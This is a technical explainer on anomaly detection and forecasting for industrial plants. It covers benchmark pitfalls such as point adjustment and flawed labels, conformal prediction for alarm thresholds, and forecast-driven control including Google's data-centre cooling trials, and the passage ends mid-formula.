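On the engines, MOMENT did far worse than a tiny neural network trained on only 512 windows of normal data. The isolation forest did almost as well as the network, so the advantage came from fitting a model to these engines, not from deep learning. However, the labels only approximate real faults, because Wen and Chen counted an engine as abnormal in its last 30 cycles before failure, whether or not anything was visibly wrong yet. They repeated the test with 15, 20 and 40 cycles, and MOMENT still did worse every time.

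The pump sounds were hard for every model. Half of the test files were anomalous, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.5. MOMENT barely beat that.

TimesFM 2.5 forecast the meter readings most accurately, with an average error of 9.3 against 10.3 for Chronos. It also had the highest AUROC, but LightGBM had the highest AUPRC, though scores on that measure were similar. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of training scores, TimesFM flagged 63% of the faulty readings, but only about one in 24 of the readings it flagged was faulty. Sudden spikes and drops were fairly easy to detect, but every model failed to detect stuck and slow meters. Wen and Chen inserted these faults themselves, so the results measure sensitivity to artificial changes, not success at finding broken equipment.

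The gap in computing requirements between MOMENT and the small autoencoder widens when they process several engine windows at once. With batches of 16 windows on the same graphics card, MOMENT needed 50 milliseconds and 691 megabytes of graphics memory, while the autoencoder needed 0.27 milliseconds and 2.6 megabytes. These times exclude loading the model and preparing the data, and they varied because of other work on the shared machine.

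All the pretrained models in this study were frozen or zero-shot, and larger or fine-tuned versions might do better. But for a plant that already has data from normal operation, these results favour first trying a small model trained on that data.

### Tuned thresholds and point adjustment

Published F1 scores can be much higher than a plant would get from the same detector. A common reason is that researchers try every threshold on the test data and report the best result. A plant can't do that, because it would need to know which future readings will be faulty. Sarfraz and colleagues disliked this practice but followed it to match earlier papers, and they also reported AUPRC as a more realistic guide.

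Point adjustment inflates scores much more. Researchers who use it count every reading in an anomalous episode as detected if the detector flags even one. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives the rationale that one alert during an episode might be enough for someone to react in time. In its worked example, the adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85.

But random alarms also hit long episodes. Suppose the tank leaks for 300 of 2,500 minutes and a useless detector flags 1% of minutes at random. On average it flags three minutes during the leak and 22 normal ones, for an F1 of 0.02. It has a 95% chance of flagging at least one minute of the leak. If it does, point adjustment counts all 300 minutes as detected, which raises precision to 0.93, recall to 1 and F1 to about 0.96.

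*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) showed in theory and by experiment that random anomaly scores could match leading methods in this way. Sarfraz and colleagues found the same on SWaT. The last column below gives their F1 by episode. It averages over attacks and alarms, so the ten-hour attack counts no more than a short one.

| Method on SWaT | F1 with point adjustment | F1 | F1 by episode |
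|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Any sensor outside its normal range | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.230 |
| Overall magnitude of the readings | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.366 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |
| Graph Deviation Network | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| TranAD, a transformer | 0.865 | 0.799 | 0.425 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |

Random guessing has the best score in the first column but not in the other two. PCA has the best ordinary F1 and the best F1 by episode, ahead of three much larger neural networks. Several methods have an ordinary F1 near 0.79, but their scores fall by about half when every episode counts equally. Catching the ten-hour attack and missing many of the others would explain the drop, although the scores alone don't prove it.

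Sarfraz and colleagues also trained linear models to imitate the neural networks. On SWaT, the linear copy of TranAD scored 0.800 and the copy of the Graph Deviation Network scored 0.808, almost the same as the originals. Anything the networks had learned that a linear model couldn't reproduce did little to help them detect the attacks.

Scores from different papers often can't be compared. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores on SWaT of 0.934 for a plain autoencoder and 0.975 for a convolutional network, while the simple networks that Sarfraz and colleagues tested scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 0.917 for ISTGPT on SWaT and WADI, a water distribution testbed. Some papers also drop some of WADI's 127 sensors without saying which. When Sarfraz and colleagues used 112 sensors instead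 of 127, the score for the same PCA method rose from 0.501 to 0.655.

### Easy anomalies and wrong labels

The recordings are also flawed. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular collections from Yahoo, NASA and others. They found that they could solve each of 316 of Yahoo's 367 series with one line of basic code, such as a rule that flags any unusually large jump between readings. They searched for the best constants for each series, so a plant couldn't use these one-liners as detectors. But if such a simple rule can solve a benchmark, the benchmark can't show that a complicated network was necessary.

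They were just as critical of the NASA spacecraft data that Hundman and colleagues used. In about half of the cases, the anomaly changed the signal by several orders of magnitude. They judged only about 10% of the cases even mildly challenging.

Wu and Keogh also found labels that look wrong. In one Yahoo series, a sudden drop is labeled an anomaly while an almost identical drop elsewhere is labeled normal, so a detector that flags both is scored as raising a false alarm. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data is one long anomaly, unlike data from a plant where faults are rare. The anomalies in some collections also tend to come near the end of a series, so a detector can score better by flagging the last part.

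Sarfraz and colleagues call SWaT flawed and unreliable and say researchers should stop using it as a benchmark, citing a personal communication from Keogh. Researchers still use it widely, partly because few alternatives contain data from physical equipment.

One response is TSB-AD, a benchmark that Liu and Paparrizos published in 2024. *PaAno* (2026) uses it because it corrects inconsistent labels and has a more realistic spread of anomalies. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026), Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues note that older methods based on distance or density often beat more complex models in TSB-AD and similar comparisons. They add that many of these older methods need the whole recording before they can score any of it, so the methods can't monitor a plant in real time.

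Researchers still disagree about what should replace point adjustment. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested newer metrics with random detectors on six collections of data. A single random run did not easily score well on any metric, but keeping the best of several runs raised some scores steeply. It took three runs to inflate affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly, and about nine to eleven to inflate metrics based on the ROC curve. Metrics based on precision and recall barely changed. Someone who tries ten settings and publishes the best one benefits from luck in much the same way, which is another reason to prefer AUPRC to AUROC.

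VUS, a family of newer metrics, gives detectors partial credit for near misses by adding a buffer around each labelled anomaly. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that a wider buffer also raises the score a random detector would get. The paper proposes subtracting that expected score to correct for this.

### Alarms on new data

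Shi and colleagues' August 2026 comparison is among the most informative for a plant engineer because it assesses how well a detector ranks readings separately from how its alarms behave. It tests five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, a testbed for industrial control systems, without point adjustment. For each detector, the team combined the residuals using the same covariance formula as Murguia and Ruths, up to a constant.

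On HAI, all five detectors ranked attacks above normal data fairly well, with AUROC between 0.84 and 0.91. The range was much wider on SWaT (0.43 to 0.89) and WADI (0.45 to 0.89). The best detector changed from one data set to the next.

The detectors raised far more false alarms than those rankings suggest. Shi and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of normal training readings exceeded it. On the SWaT test data, four of the five detectors each flagged about 80% of normal readings. Three of those four, including the Graph Deviation Network and NSIBF, still had AUROC scores above 0.8, because attacks tended to score higher than normal operation even though normal operation now scored far above the threshold. The fifth detector, GeCo, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged only 1.3% of normal readings.

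This looks like drift, a change over time in the plant, its sensors or its operation that makes a trained model less accurate, although the test can't identify the physical cause. One remedy is to adjust the alarm threshold as recent scores change. This cut NSIBF's false alarm rate to 3.3%, and the detector still flagged 71% of attack readings. With the same remedy, the Graph Deviation Network had a false alarm rate of 10.4% and flagged only 16% of attack readings.

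Another remedy is to recalculate what counts as normal from recent data. For the Graph Deviation Network, this cut the false alarm rate to 1.3% and raised recall to 35%. But a long attack can enter the recent data and start to count as normal. GeCo had no drift problem before such an update, and its AUROC on SWaT fell by 0.37 from 0.89 afterward. Shi and colleagues got the best results by updating only when a detector's residuals were high for most of the recording. This raised the average AUROC from 0.751 to 0.809, but the rule needs the complete recording, so it isn't ready for live use.

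A threshold may not produce the false alarm rate engineers chose, even without obvious drift. On the HAI dataset, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal readings flagged 2.19%. At one score a minute, that is about 32 false alarms a day instead of seven.

The same study gives further evidence that better forecasts don't guarantee better detection. Adding a small layer to the Graph Deviation Network reduced its squared forecast error on normal HAI data by 27%. Average precision fell from 0.573 to 0.452 when the team recalculated the normal range of residuals for the improved model, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old range.

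### Evidence from working plants

Public results from working plants are scarce because companies usually treat process data as proprietary and a plant that runs well records few faults. According to *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026), the only open data on chemical processes until recently came from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation from 1993. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) tests five approaches on the simulation's 20 faults.

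*NoBOOM* (Wagner, Hartung and colleagues, 2025) released the first collection of real chemical process data for anomaly detection. It includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF and data from laboratory and pilot plants. The industrial data are the most realistic but the hardest to interpret, because BASF disclosed much less about its process and anomalies than the universities did about theirs. The laboratory data have fuller notes. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) argues that a small distillation plant can reproduce most types of fault that occur at industrial scale.

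The first results suggest that lessons from the water testbeds may not apply elsewhere. When Shi and colleagues tried their update rule on NoBOOM's short batch runs, it recommended an update for 17 recordings, but results improved on only five of them.

A recording, even a real one, also can't show how operators would respond to the alarms. Learning that requires a trial in which operators use a detector for months and someone checks what each alarm led to. The SMAP pilot that Hundman and colleagues describe came close, but it monitored a satellite, not an industrial plant.

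## How can a forecast's uncertainty be measured?

To avoid excess false alarms like those on HAI, engineers need to know how far and how often normal readings stray from the forecast. Many forecasting models provide this information by outputting a range as well as a single value. Engineers can also work it out from the model's past errors.

### Noise and ignorance

A forecast can be wrong because the process is noisy or because the model is ignorant. In the water tank, people turn taps on and off unpredictably, so the level a minute from now would vary a little even if the model were perfect. Ignorance comes from having too little data, or the wrong kind. Suppose the fire brigade sometimes draws water from the tank for a drill, and engineers estimate the effect by averaging n past drills. If the level varies from drill to drill with standard deviation σ, the variance of the forecast error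 at the next drill is

σ² + σ²/n.

More drills shrink the second term, which comes from ignorance, but not the first, which comes from noise. With σ at 0.03 m, the standard deviation of the error falls from 0.042 m after one drill to 0.0301 m after 100.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. A factory's water use looks like noise if the inputs don't include the factory's schedule. The formula also leaves out the most serious kind of ignorance, which is about events missing from the data. If no water main has burst while the plant was recording, for example, the data can't be used to estimate the effect of a burst.

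### How models express uncertainty

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts pretrained models into four groups by how they represent uncertainty. Some, such as Lag-Llama, predict the parameters of a probability curve, including its spread. The original Chronos divides the possible values into bins and gives each a probability. Sundial generates many possible futures, and the spread among them measures the uncertainty. TimesFM and newer versions of Chronos predict quantiles directly. The 90% quantile is the value the reading should stay below nine times out of ten.

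A model learns to predict a quantile by minimising a lopsided penalty. For the 90% quantile, the penalty is 0.9 for each centimetre the reading is above the prediction and 0.1 for each centimetre it is below. Raising the prediction slightly lowers the penalty for every reading above it and increases the penalty, by one-ninth as much, for every reading below it. These changes cancel out when one reading in ten is above the prediction, which is the definition of the 90% quantile.

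That balance holds for the training data but may not hold for a new plant. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that a 90% interval contains the reading about 90% of the time. For the tank, an interval of 1.95 to 2.05 m contains about 90% of readings when the standard deviation of the error is 0.03 m. If the standard deviation grows to 0.04 m and the interval stays the same, it contains 79% of them.

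The same change degrades alarms much more than intervals. An error of 0.12 m used to be four standard deviations, and errors at least that large occurred about once in 16,000 readings. It is now three standard deviations, and errors at least that large occur once in 370 readings, about 43 times as often.

### Are pretrained models calibrated?

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested five pretrained models zero-shot on six datasets. For each quantile from 10% to 90%, it compared the stated probability with the share of actual values that fell below the prediction. The average difference is the calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated model and at most 0.5. The error was near or below 0.05 on most datasets, and the models were not consistently too confident or too cautious. All five were poorly calibrated on monthly patent counts, with errors between 0.15 and 0.26.

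The models easily beat ARIMA, a classical linear method, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage because ARIMA seems to have been set up poorly. On pure random noise, where ARIMA can in principle be perfect, its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. None of the six collections came from an industrial plant.

Long forecasts were less reliable. Many models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once, so they add their own forecasts to the input to forecast further. If they add only the middle forecast, the model processes it as if it were a measurement, and its uncertainty is lost. Adler and colleagues found that every model that fed its forecasts back was overconfident over 256 steps, even with methods that carry some of the uncertainty forward. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast that far without this feedback, tended to be better calibrated.

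The 2026 comparison is larger, covering 14 models and 55 dataset configurations, and its results are less favourable. Average calibration error ranges from 0.048 for Moirai-Large to 0.147 for Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest, since several models in the second also had errors near 0.05. But the second study also tested for errors that cancel out in an average.

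Suppose a model's 90% quantile for the tank is too high one minute ahead, with 95% of readings below it, and too low an hour ahead, with 85% below it. The average is exactly 90%, which hides both errors. When the researchers measured each forecast distance separately, the calibration error rose by 40% on average. Errors also depended on the predicted value, and a plant's alarms matter most at extreme values. When Moirai-Small forecast peaks in air pollution, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile.

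Engineers can correct a model's stated probabilities without retraining it. If only 77% of readings fall inside the model's 90% intervals, they can use wider intervals and label those as 90%. On one set of Seattle traffic data, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2 from 77% to 91%. Across all models, a correction fitted to the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the overall calibration error on later ones by 37%. Fitting it to a random fifth instead reduced the error by 67%, so change over time probably accounts for much of the remaining error. A single correction also can't fix the tank example above, because it moves both quantiles in the same direction, which improves one forecast distance only by making the other worse.

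These tests mostly cover quantiles between 10% and 90%, but a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate depends on the most extreme 0.1% of the forecast distribution. Adler and colleagues leave tests of these extreme quantiles to future work.

### From past errors to a p-value

Conformal prediction turns past forecast errors into intervals or alarm thresholds with a stated error rate. It works even if the model doesn't output probabilities and its errors don't follow a bell curve. The split version trains the model on one set of data and measures its errors on another.

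Engineers first run the finished model on a stretch of normal operation and collect n absolute errors. When a new reading arrives, the software counts how many past errors are at least as large as the new one and calculates

p = (1 + number of past errors at least as large) / (n + 1).

The result is a p-value, the probability of an error at least this extreme in normal operation. Suppose the tank's nine past errors, in centimetres, are 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.4, 4.1 and 5.6. A new error of 4.5 cm has one past error above it, so p is 2/10, or 0.2. An error of 6 cm has none above it, so p is 0.1.

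The calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations would not change their joint probability. If the new error is exchangeable with the nine old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) shows that most of conformal prediction follows from basic facts like this one.

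The smallest p-value is 1/(n + 1), because the new error is itself included in the count. With nine past errors, a 6 cm error and a 60 cm error both get 0.1 if they exceed all nine. A false alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 past errors, which take about 17 hours to collect at one a minute. An alarm then sounds only if the new error exceeds all 999. A bell curve assigns a four-standard-deviation error a probability of about one in 16,000, and without assuming that curve, engineers would need about 11 days of data to reach a p-value that small.

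The same ranking gives an interval. For 90% coverage with nine past errors, the software takes the ninth smallest, 5.6 cm, and adds it to and subtracts it from the forecast. If the requested error rate is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past errors, the interval is infinitely wide.

The 0.1% rate is also an average over all the sets of 999 errors the engineers might have collected. If they record an unusually calm stretch, the threshold will be too low for as long as they use it. When the errors are independent, the chance that all 999 fall below the level that 0.3% of normal errors exceed is 0.997⁹⁹⁹, or about 5%. So about one plant in 20 would have more than three times the intended number of false alarms. Collecting 9,999 errors and setting the alarm for the largest 0.1% reduces the typical deviation from the 0.1% target from 0.1 to 0.03 percentage points.

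### When the order of the readings matters

Plant data usually aren't exchangeable. If a burst of demand makes one forecast too high, the next few will probably be too high as well, so false alarms come in clusters. A seventeen-hour sample of errors that starts in the afternoon may miss the morning peak. Pumps wear and sensors drift, so last month's errors may be smaller than today's.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past error a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for errors that should resemble the next one. The p-value becomes

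p = (1 + total weight of past errors at least as large) / (1 + total weight).

They also prove a limit on the damage when exchangeability fails. The false alarm rate can exceed the target α by at most

(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the probabilities would change if the new error swapped places with past error i, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage.

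This limit is more reassuring for a 90% interval than for an alarm. Suppose 99 of the tank's 999 past errors date from before a pump repair and have a dᵢ of 0.1, while the rest match the present. With equal weights, the excess is at most 9.9/1,000, or about 1 percentage point. A 90% interval would still cover at least 89% of outcomes, but an alarm designed for a 0.1% false alarm rate could have a rate of about 1.1%.

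A common choice is to give older errors less weight, for example by multiplying each weight by 0.99 every minute. The total weight can then never exceed 99, so the smallest possible p-value is 1%. A lower false-alarm rate requires the weights to fade more slowly. For a rate of 0.1%, the factor must be at least 0.999, so an error takes at least 11.5 hours to lose half its weight.

Barber and colleagues tested weighted conformal intervals on electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long period, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

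Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the target instead of the weights. After each reading, the software updates the error rate it uses for the next interval:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the reading fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel when one reading in ten is a miss. In a test on share prices, intervals without this adjustment failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted intervals kept their coverage near 90%.

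The long-run rate is correct for any data at all, even if the plant changes without warning. After T readings, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting value. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream of data.

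The guarantee is weaker still for rare alarms. With a target of 0.1% and the same step size of 0.005, it takes about 200,800 readings, or 139 days at one a minute, before the formula guarantees even that the alarm rate is no more than double the target. The first alarm also lowers αₜ from 0.001 to about −0.004. A negative αₜ makes the interval infinitely wide, so no reading can set off an alarm until αₜ is back above zero. At 0.000005 a minute, that takes about 13 hours. A smaller step avoids this, but the guarantee then takes even longer to reach. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 for 90% intervals, and copying it into an alarm system would produce a very poor detector.

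### Learning the weights from past errors

Martinez Gil and colleagues at IBM Research built a detector that learns the weights it uses to calculate p-values. It uses a pretrained model without further training and needs only a short record to start. The model forecasts each reading 15 times, from one to 15 steps ahead. The detector converts each of the 15 errors into a weighted p-value and takes the median, so a single odd forecast can't cause an alarm.

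In normal operation, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. After every ten readings, the software checks the latest p-values and adjusts the weights on past errors to make later p-values more even. If too many are low, it gives more weight to large past errors, which raises the p-values that follow. The total weight must stay above 99 so that the smallest possible p-value is no more than 1%. A plant would have to raise the minimum total weight to 999 to be sure of a 0.1% alarm rate.

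The team first tested the method on simulated data with a drifting or jumping average, for which the true p-values were known. The method's p-values were closer to the true ones than those from a fixed record of 100 errors or an equally weighted record of the latest 2,000. The team then ran the method on seven collections of single-signal recordings, including data from NASA's Curiosity rover and Yahoo. The table compares the method with a fixed conformal threshold and with a bell curve fitted to the errors. Calibration error here is the gap between the chosen threshold and the resulting false alarm rate.

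| Forecaster | How errors become scores | False alarm rate | Calibration error | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | Learned weights | 7.7% | 0.025 | 0.355 |
| | Fixed conformal | 11.1% | 0.038 | 0.310 |
| | Bell curve | 12.3% | 0.075 | 0.265 |
| TiRex | Learned weights | 8.4% | 0.025 | 0.344 |
| | Fixed conformal | 10.7% | 0.038 | 0.308 |
| | Bell curve | 11.9% | 0.090 | 0.270 |
| Trained convolutional network | Forecast error | 8.3% | 0.643 | 0.269 |

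Learned weights did best on all three measures with both forecasters. The trained network's scores weren't designed to be p-values, so its huge calibration error counts less against it. However, the error means that an operator couldn't set the network's threshold by choosing a false alarm rate.

But the false alarm rates are far too high for a control room. At one reading a minute, a rate of 7.7% means about 111 false alarms a day. The team chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the labelled test data, so these rates don't show what would happen if an engineer set a target false alarm rate of 0.1%. A typical calibration error of 0.025 is 25 times that target. At low thresholds, the learned weights usually kept the false alarm rate closer to the requested level than the other two methods did, or kept it below that level.

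The most relevant test for a water company used a recording of drinking-water quality with nine signals and over 138,000 readings. The detector calculated a p-value for each signal and combined them with Fisher's method, a standard formula that assumes the p-values are independent. With the forecasting model Chronos, the false alarm rate was 3.0%, compared with 13.9% for the trained network, but the network ranked the readings better, with an AUPRC of 0.294 compared with 0.231. Replacing Fisher's method with the harmonic mean raised the calibration error from 0.014 to 0.316, so the choice of formula mattered more than the choice between Chronos and TiRex, another forecasting model.

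Barber and colleagues' proof requires weights fixed in advance, but Martinez Gil and colleagues adjust theirs in response to the data. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover their detector, and the evidence for the detector comes mainly from the experiments.

### Why most alarms are false

A p-value of 0.001 does not mean that a fault is 99.9% likely. That depends on how often faults occur. Suppose the tank's detector makes one decision a minute with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the tank has one real fault every 100 days, and the detector catches 90% of faults. It makes 1,440 decisions a day, so it raises 1.44 false alarms a day, or 144 in 100 days. Over the same period it raises an average of 0.9 real alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

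0.9 / (0.9 + 144) = 0.6%.

An operator would investigate about 160 false alarms for each real one. The next table repeats the calculation for other false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | Past errors needed | Time to collect them | False alarms in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1.7 hours | 1,440 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 17 hours | 144 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 7 days | 14.4 | 6% |
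| 0.001% | 99,999 | 69 days | 1.44 | 38% |

The last column is optimistic because it is based on the detector still catching 90% of faults at the stricter thresholds, when in practice it would catch fewer. Collecting the errors for the bottom row also takes 69 days, and the plant may drift enough in that time to make the early errors useless.

Scoring the tank less often also reduces false alarms. A detector that scores it once an hour at a 0.1% false alarm rate raises 2.4 false alarms in 100 days, so 27% of its alarms would be real if it still caught 90% of faults. But it could take an hour to detect a jammed outlet, and the water would reach the high-level switch in 10 minutes. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to one in a million if errors were independent. Because errors cluster, the real improvement is smaller, and engineers would have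 to measure it.

### Faults that the guarantee doesn't cover

Conformal prediction limits false alarms but not missed faults. A program that ignored the sensors and sounded alarms at random, an average of once every 1,000 minutes, would have a false alarm rate of 0.1% but would detect faults only by chance. Detection depends on whether faults produce larger forecast errors than normal operation does, and some faults don't. A stuck meter, like those in Wen and Chen's tests, may have unusually small errors and therefore high p-values. Martinez Gil and colleagues note that the same method can also flag unusually low errors, which might catch a frozen reading.

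The false alarm rate is also an average over all operating conditions. Suppose the tank's pump runs steadily 90% of the time and is starting or stopping the other 10%. A false alarm rate of 0.01% in steady running and 0.91% during starts and stops averages 0.1%. Operators would then get nearly all their false alarms when they are busiest, and might learn to ignore the alarm when pumps are under the most strain. Engineers can keep a separate record of errors for each condition, an approach Barber and colleagues trace to earlier work on "Mondrian" conformal prediction. But they would need 999 errors for each condition. If the pump spends only ten minutes a day starting up, collecting that many for startups takes 100 days.

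Adaptive methods have a more serious weakness. Their record of past errors, like a forecaster's context window, can fill with faulty readings, which then count as normal. Suppose the detector compares each error with the previous 999 errors, and the gap between the level sensor and the flow balance suddenly grows to 12 cm and stays there. The first faulty reading produces an error larger than any in the record and sets off the alarm. A minute later, that error is in the record too. After that, the alarm sounds only when a new error exceeds every earlier faulty one, so alarms soon become rare.

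A slow fault may never cause an alarm. If a sensor's error grows by 1 mm a day, it grows by only 0.7 mm over the 17 hours that the record covers, which is too little to distinguish from the noise. After 100 days the sensor is wrong by 10 cm, but the p-values still look normal.

Martinez Gil and colleagues say their detector "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution" after flagging the start of an anomaly, which they consider an advantage because it reduces repeated alarms. That is reasonable if someone responds to the first alarm, but if the operator misses it, the silence that follows looks like a recovery. The method of Gibbs and Candès goes further by pushing the total alarm rate towards the target whether the plant is healthy or broken.

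Engineers could leave flagged readings out of the record of recent errors, but then a harmless change, such as a new pump, would keep setting off alarms until someone intervened. They could instead keep a second, fixed record of errors from a period when they had checked the equipment. If a new error had an ordinary p-value against the recent record but a tiny one against the fixed record, that would point to a lasting change. Comparing the two wouldn't distinguish a fault from a new way of running the plant, so a person would still have to decide which errors to accept as normal.

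### Using the interval to control the tank

A controller can use the width of an interval to decide how cautious to be. Suppose a model forecasts the tank's level half an hour ahead, and the controller must keep the top of the interval below the high alarm at 2.30 m. If the interval extends 5 cm above the forecast, the controller can let the forecast level rise to 2.25 m. If it extends 20 cm, the forecast level can rise only to 2.10 m. At 35 cm, even the usual level of 2.00 m is too high, and the software could hand over to its fallback, the simpler control or manual operation the plant uses when the AI system is not trusted.

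The basic conformal interval has the same width at every moment, so it doesn't reflect changes in uncertainty. One remedy is to divide the size of each past error by the standard deviation the model predicted at the time, then rank the results. If 90% of these scaled errors are below 2, the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus twice the predicted standard deviation. The margin on either side is then 6 cm on a quiet night, when the model predicts a standard deviation of 3 cm, and 20 cm during a storm, when it predicts 10 cm. Gibbs and Candès describe a similar method that stretches or shrinks a model's own quantiles.

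Adjusting the intervals using past errors corrects their average width, but the model's output still determines which moments get the wide intervals. A model whose training data included no burst mains may predict a small standard deviation during one, so a narrow interval doesn't prove that the forecast is safe to act on. A controller also needs some check that current conditions resemble those in the training data.

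A controller that plans ahead has to stay within limits for the whole period, and separate intervals for each minute don't ensure that. If 30 one-minute intervals each have 90% coverage and their errors are independent, the chance that all 30 contain the reading is only 4%. Real errors are correlated, so the chance is higher, but usually well below 90%. Engineers can instead record the largest amount by which the level exceeded its forecast in each past half-hour and rank those values. For a 1% chance of exceeding the limit, they need at least 99 half-hours of normal operation, or about two days.

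## How do forecasts come to drive control?

A forecast affects a plant only when a person or program acts on it. An operator may respond to an alarm, or software may trip a pump or isolate equipment automatically. Software can also change a set point and leave a conventional controller to make the adjustment. In model predictive control, software repeatedly forecasts the effects of candidate actions and applies the best one within set limits. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, and so learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on readings.

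### One wrong forecast in the tank

Suppose the tank is at 2.00 m, with the pump delivering 24 cubic metres an hour and the town drawing the same. The model forecasts that demand is about to fall to 17, which would raise the level to 2.35 m in half an hour, above the high alarm at 2.30 m. But demand stays at 24, so the level forecast is 35 cm too high.

If the forecast only triggers an alarm, the operator spends perhaps five minutes checking the flow meters and leaves the pump alone. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% and one decision a minute, that means about ten wasted checks a week. Some suppliers leave control to the operator. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes the automation company's AI as supporting operators' decisions without directly controlling the process.

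If the forecast trips the pump, the tank's level falls 4 cm a minute. It reaches the low alarm at 1.70 m after seven and a half minutes, and the tank is empty after 50 minutes unless someone restarts the pump.

If the software can only change the set point, it might lower the target to 1.80 m, the lowest that engineers allow. Under the proportional rule, the level settles there after about half an hour. The tank then holds 2 cubic metres less than before, which is five minutes' supply. The loss can't get any bigger, however wrong the forecast is.

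Model predictive control is harder to judge. Suppose the controller picks the flow that should bring the level to 2.00 m in half an hour, and recalculates every five minutes. An extra cubic metre an hour raises the level by 5 cm in that time, so with a forecast demand of 17 the controller sets the flow to

17 + 20 × (2.00 − level in metres).

The controller sets the pump's flow to 17 for the first five minutes, and the level falls by about 6 cm. After the next measurement, it raises the flow only to about 18. If the demand forecast stays wrong, the level reaches the low alarm in just under an hour and eventually settles at 1.65 m, 35 cm below the target. Fresh measurements stop the fall, but the forecast error causes an equal error in the level. Engineers can remove the level error by adding the latest forecast errors to the next forecast. The controller can always keep the flow within its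 limit because it sets the flow itself, but it can be sure of keeping the future level within a limit only if the forecast is right.

With a learned policy, nobody can work out the effect of the forecast error by hand, so engineers have to run the policy to find out. They might set the reward to the negative of the pump's electricity cost, with a large penalty whenever the water level leaves the range of 1.80 to 2.20 m. Training, usually in a simulator, then adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A policy trained with perfect demand forecasts would probably follow a wrong forecast closely, while one trained with unreliable forecasts might keep more water in reserve.

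### Cooling at Google and in two buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, and operators applied them by hand. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the operators found this too much work and asked whether the energy savings were possible without the manual work. The companies then let the software control the cooling directly.

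Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks forecast how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The software estimates its confidence in each action and discards the low-confidence ones. It checks the best remaining actions against a list of safety limits that the operators wrote, and the data centre's local control system checks them again against its own limits. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the local system then returns to its conventional rules without a sudden change in the cooling.

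Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling improved on each site's past performance by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. These are the company's own figures, and other changes during those months could account for part of the gain.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides much better evidence. A team from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane tested a similar system on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller for three months. The team excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the other building.

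Trane's rules were a fair baseline because engineers had tuned them before the test. The AI's advantage shrank in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the equipment ran near capacity and there was less to optimise.

The system chose 12 settings at a time, including water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations that obeyed fixed limits on the settings. Ten neural networks forecast the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within bounds. The system kept a combination only if

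μ + σ ≤ u,

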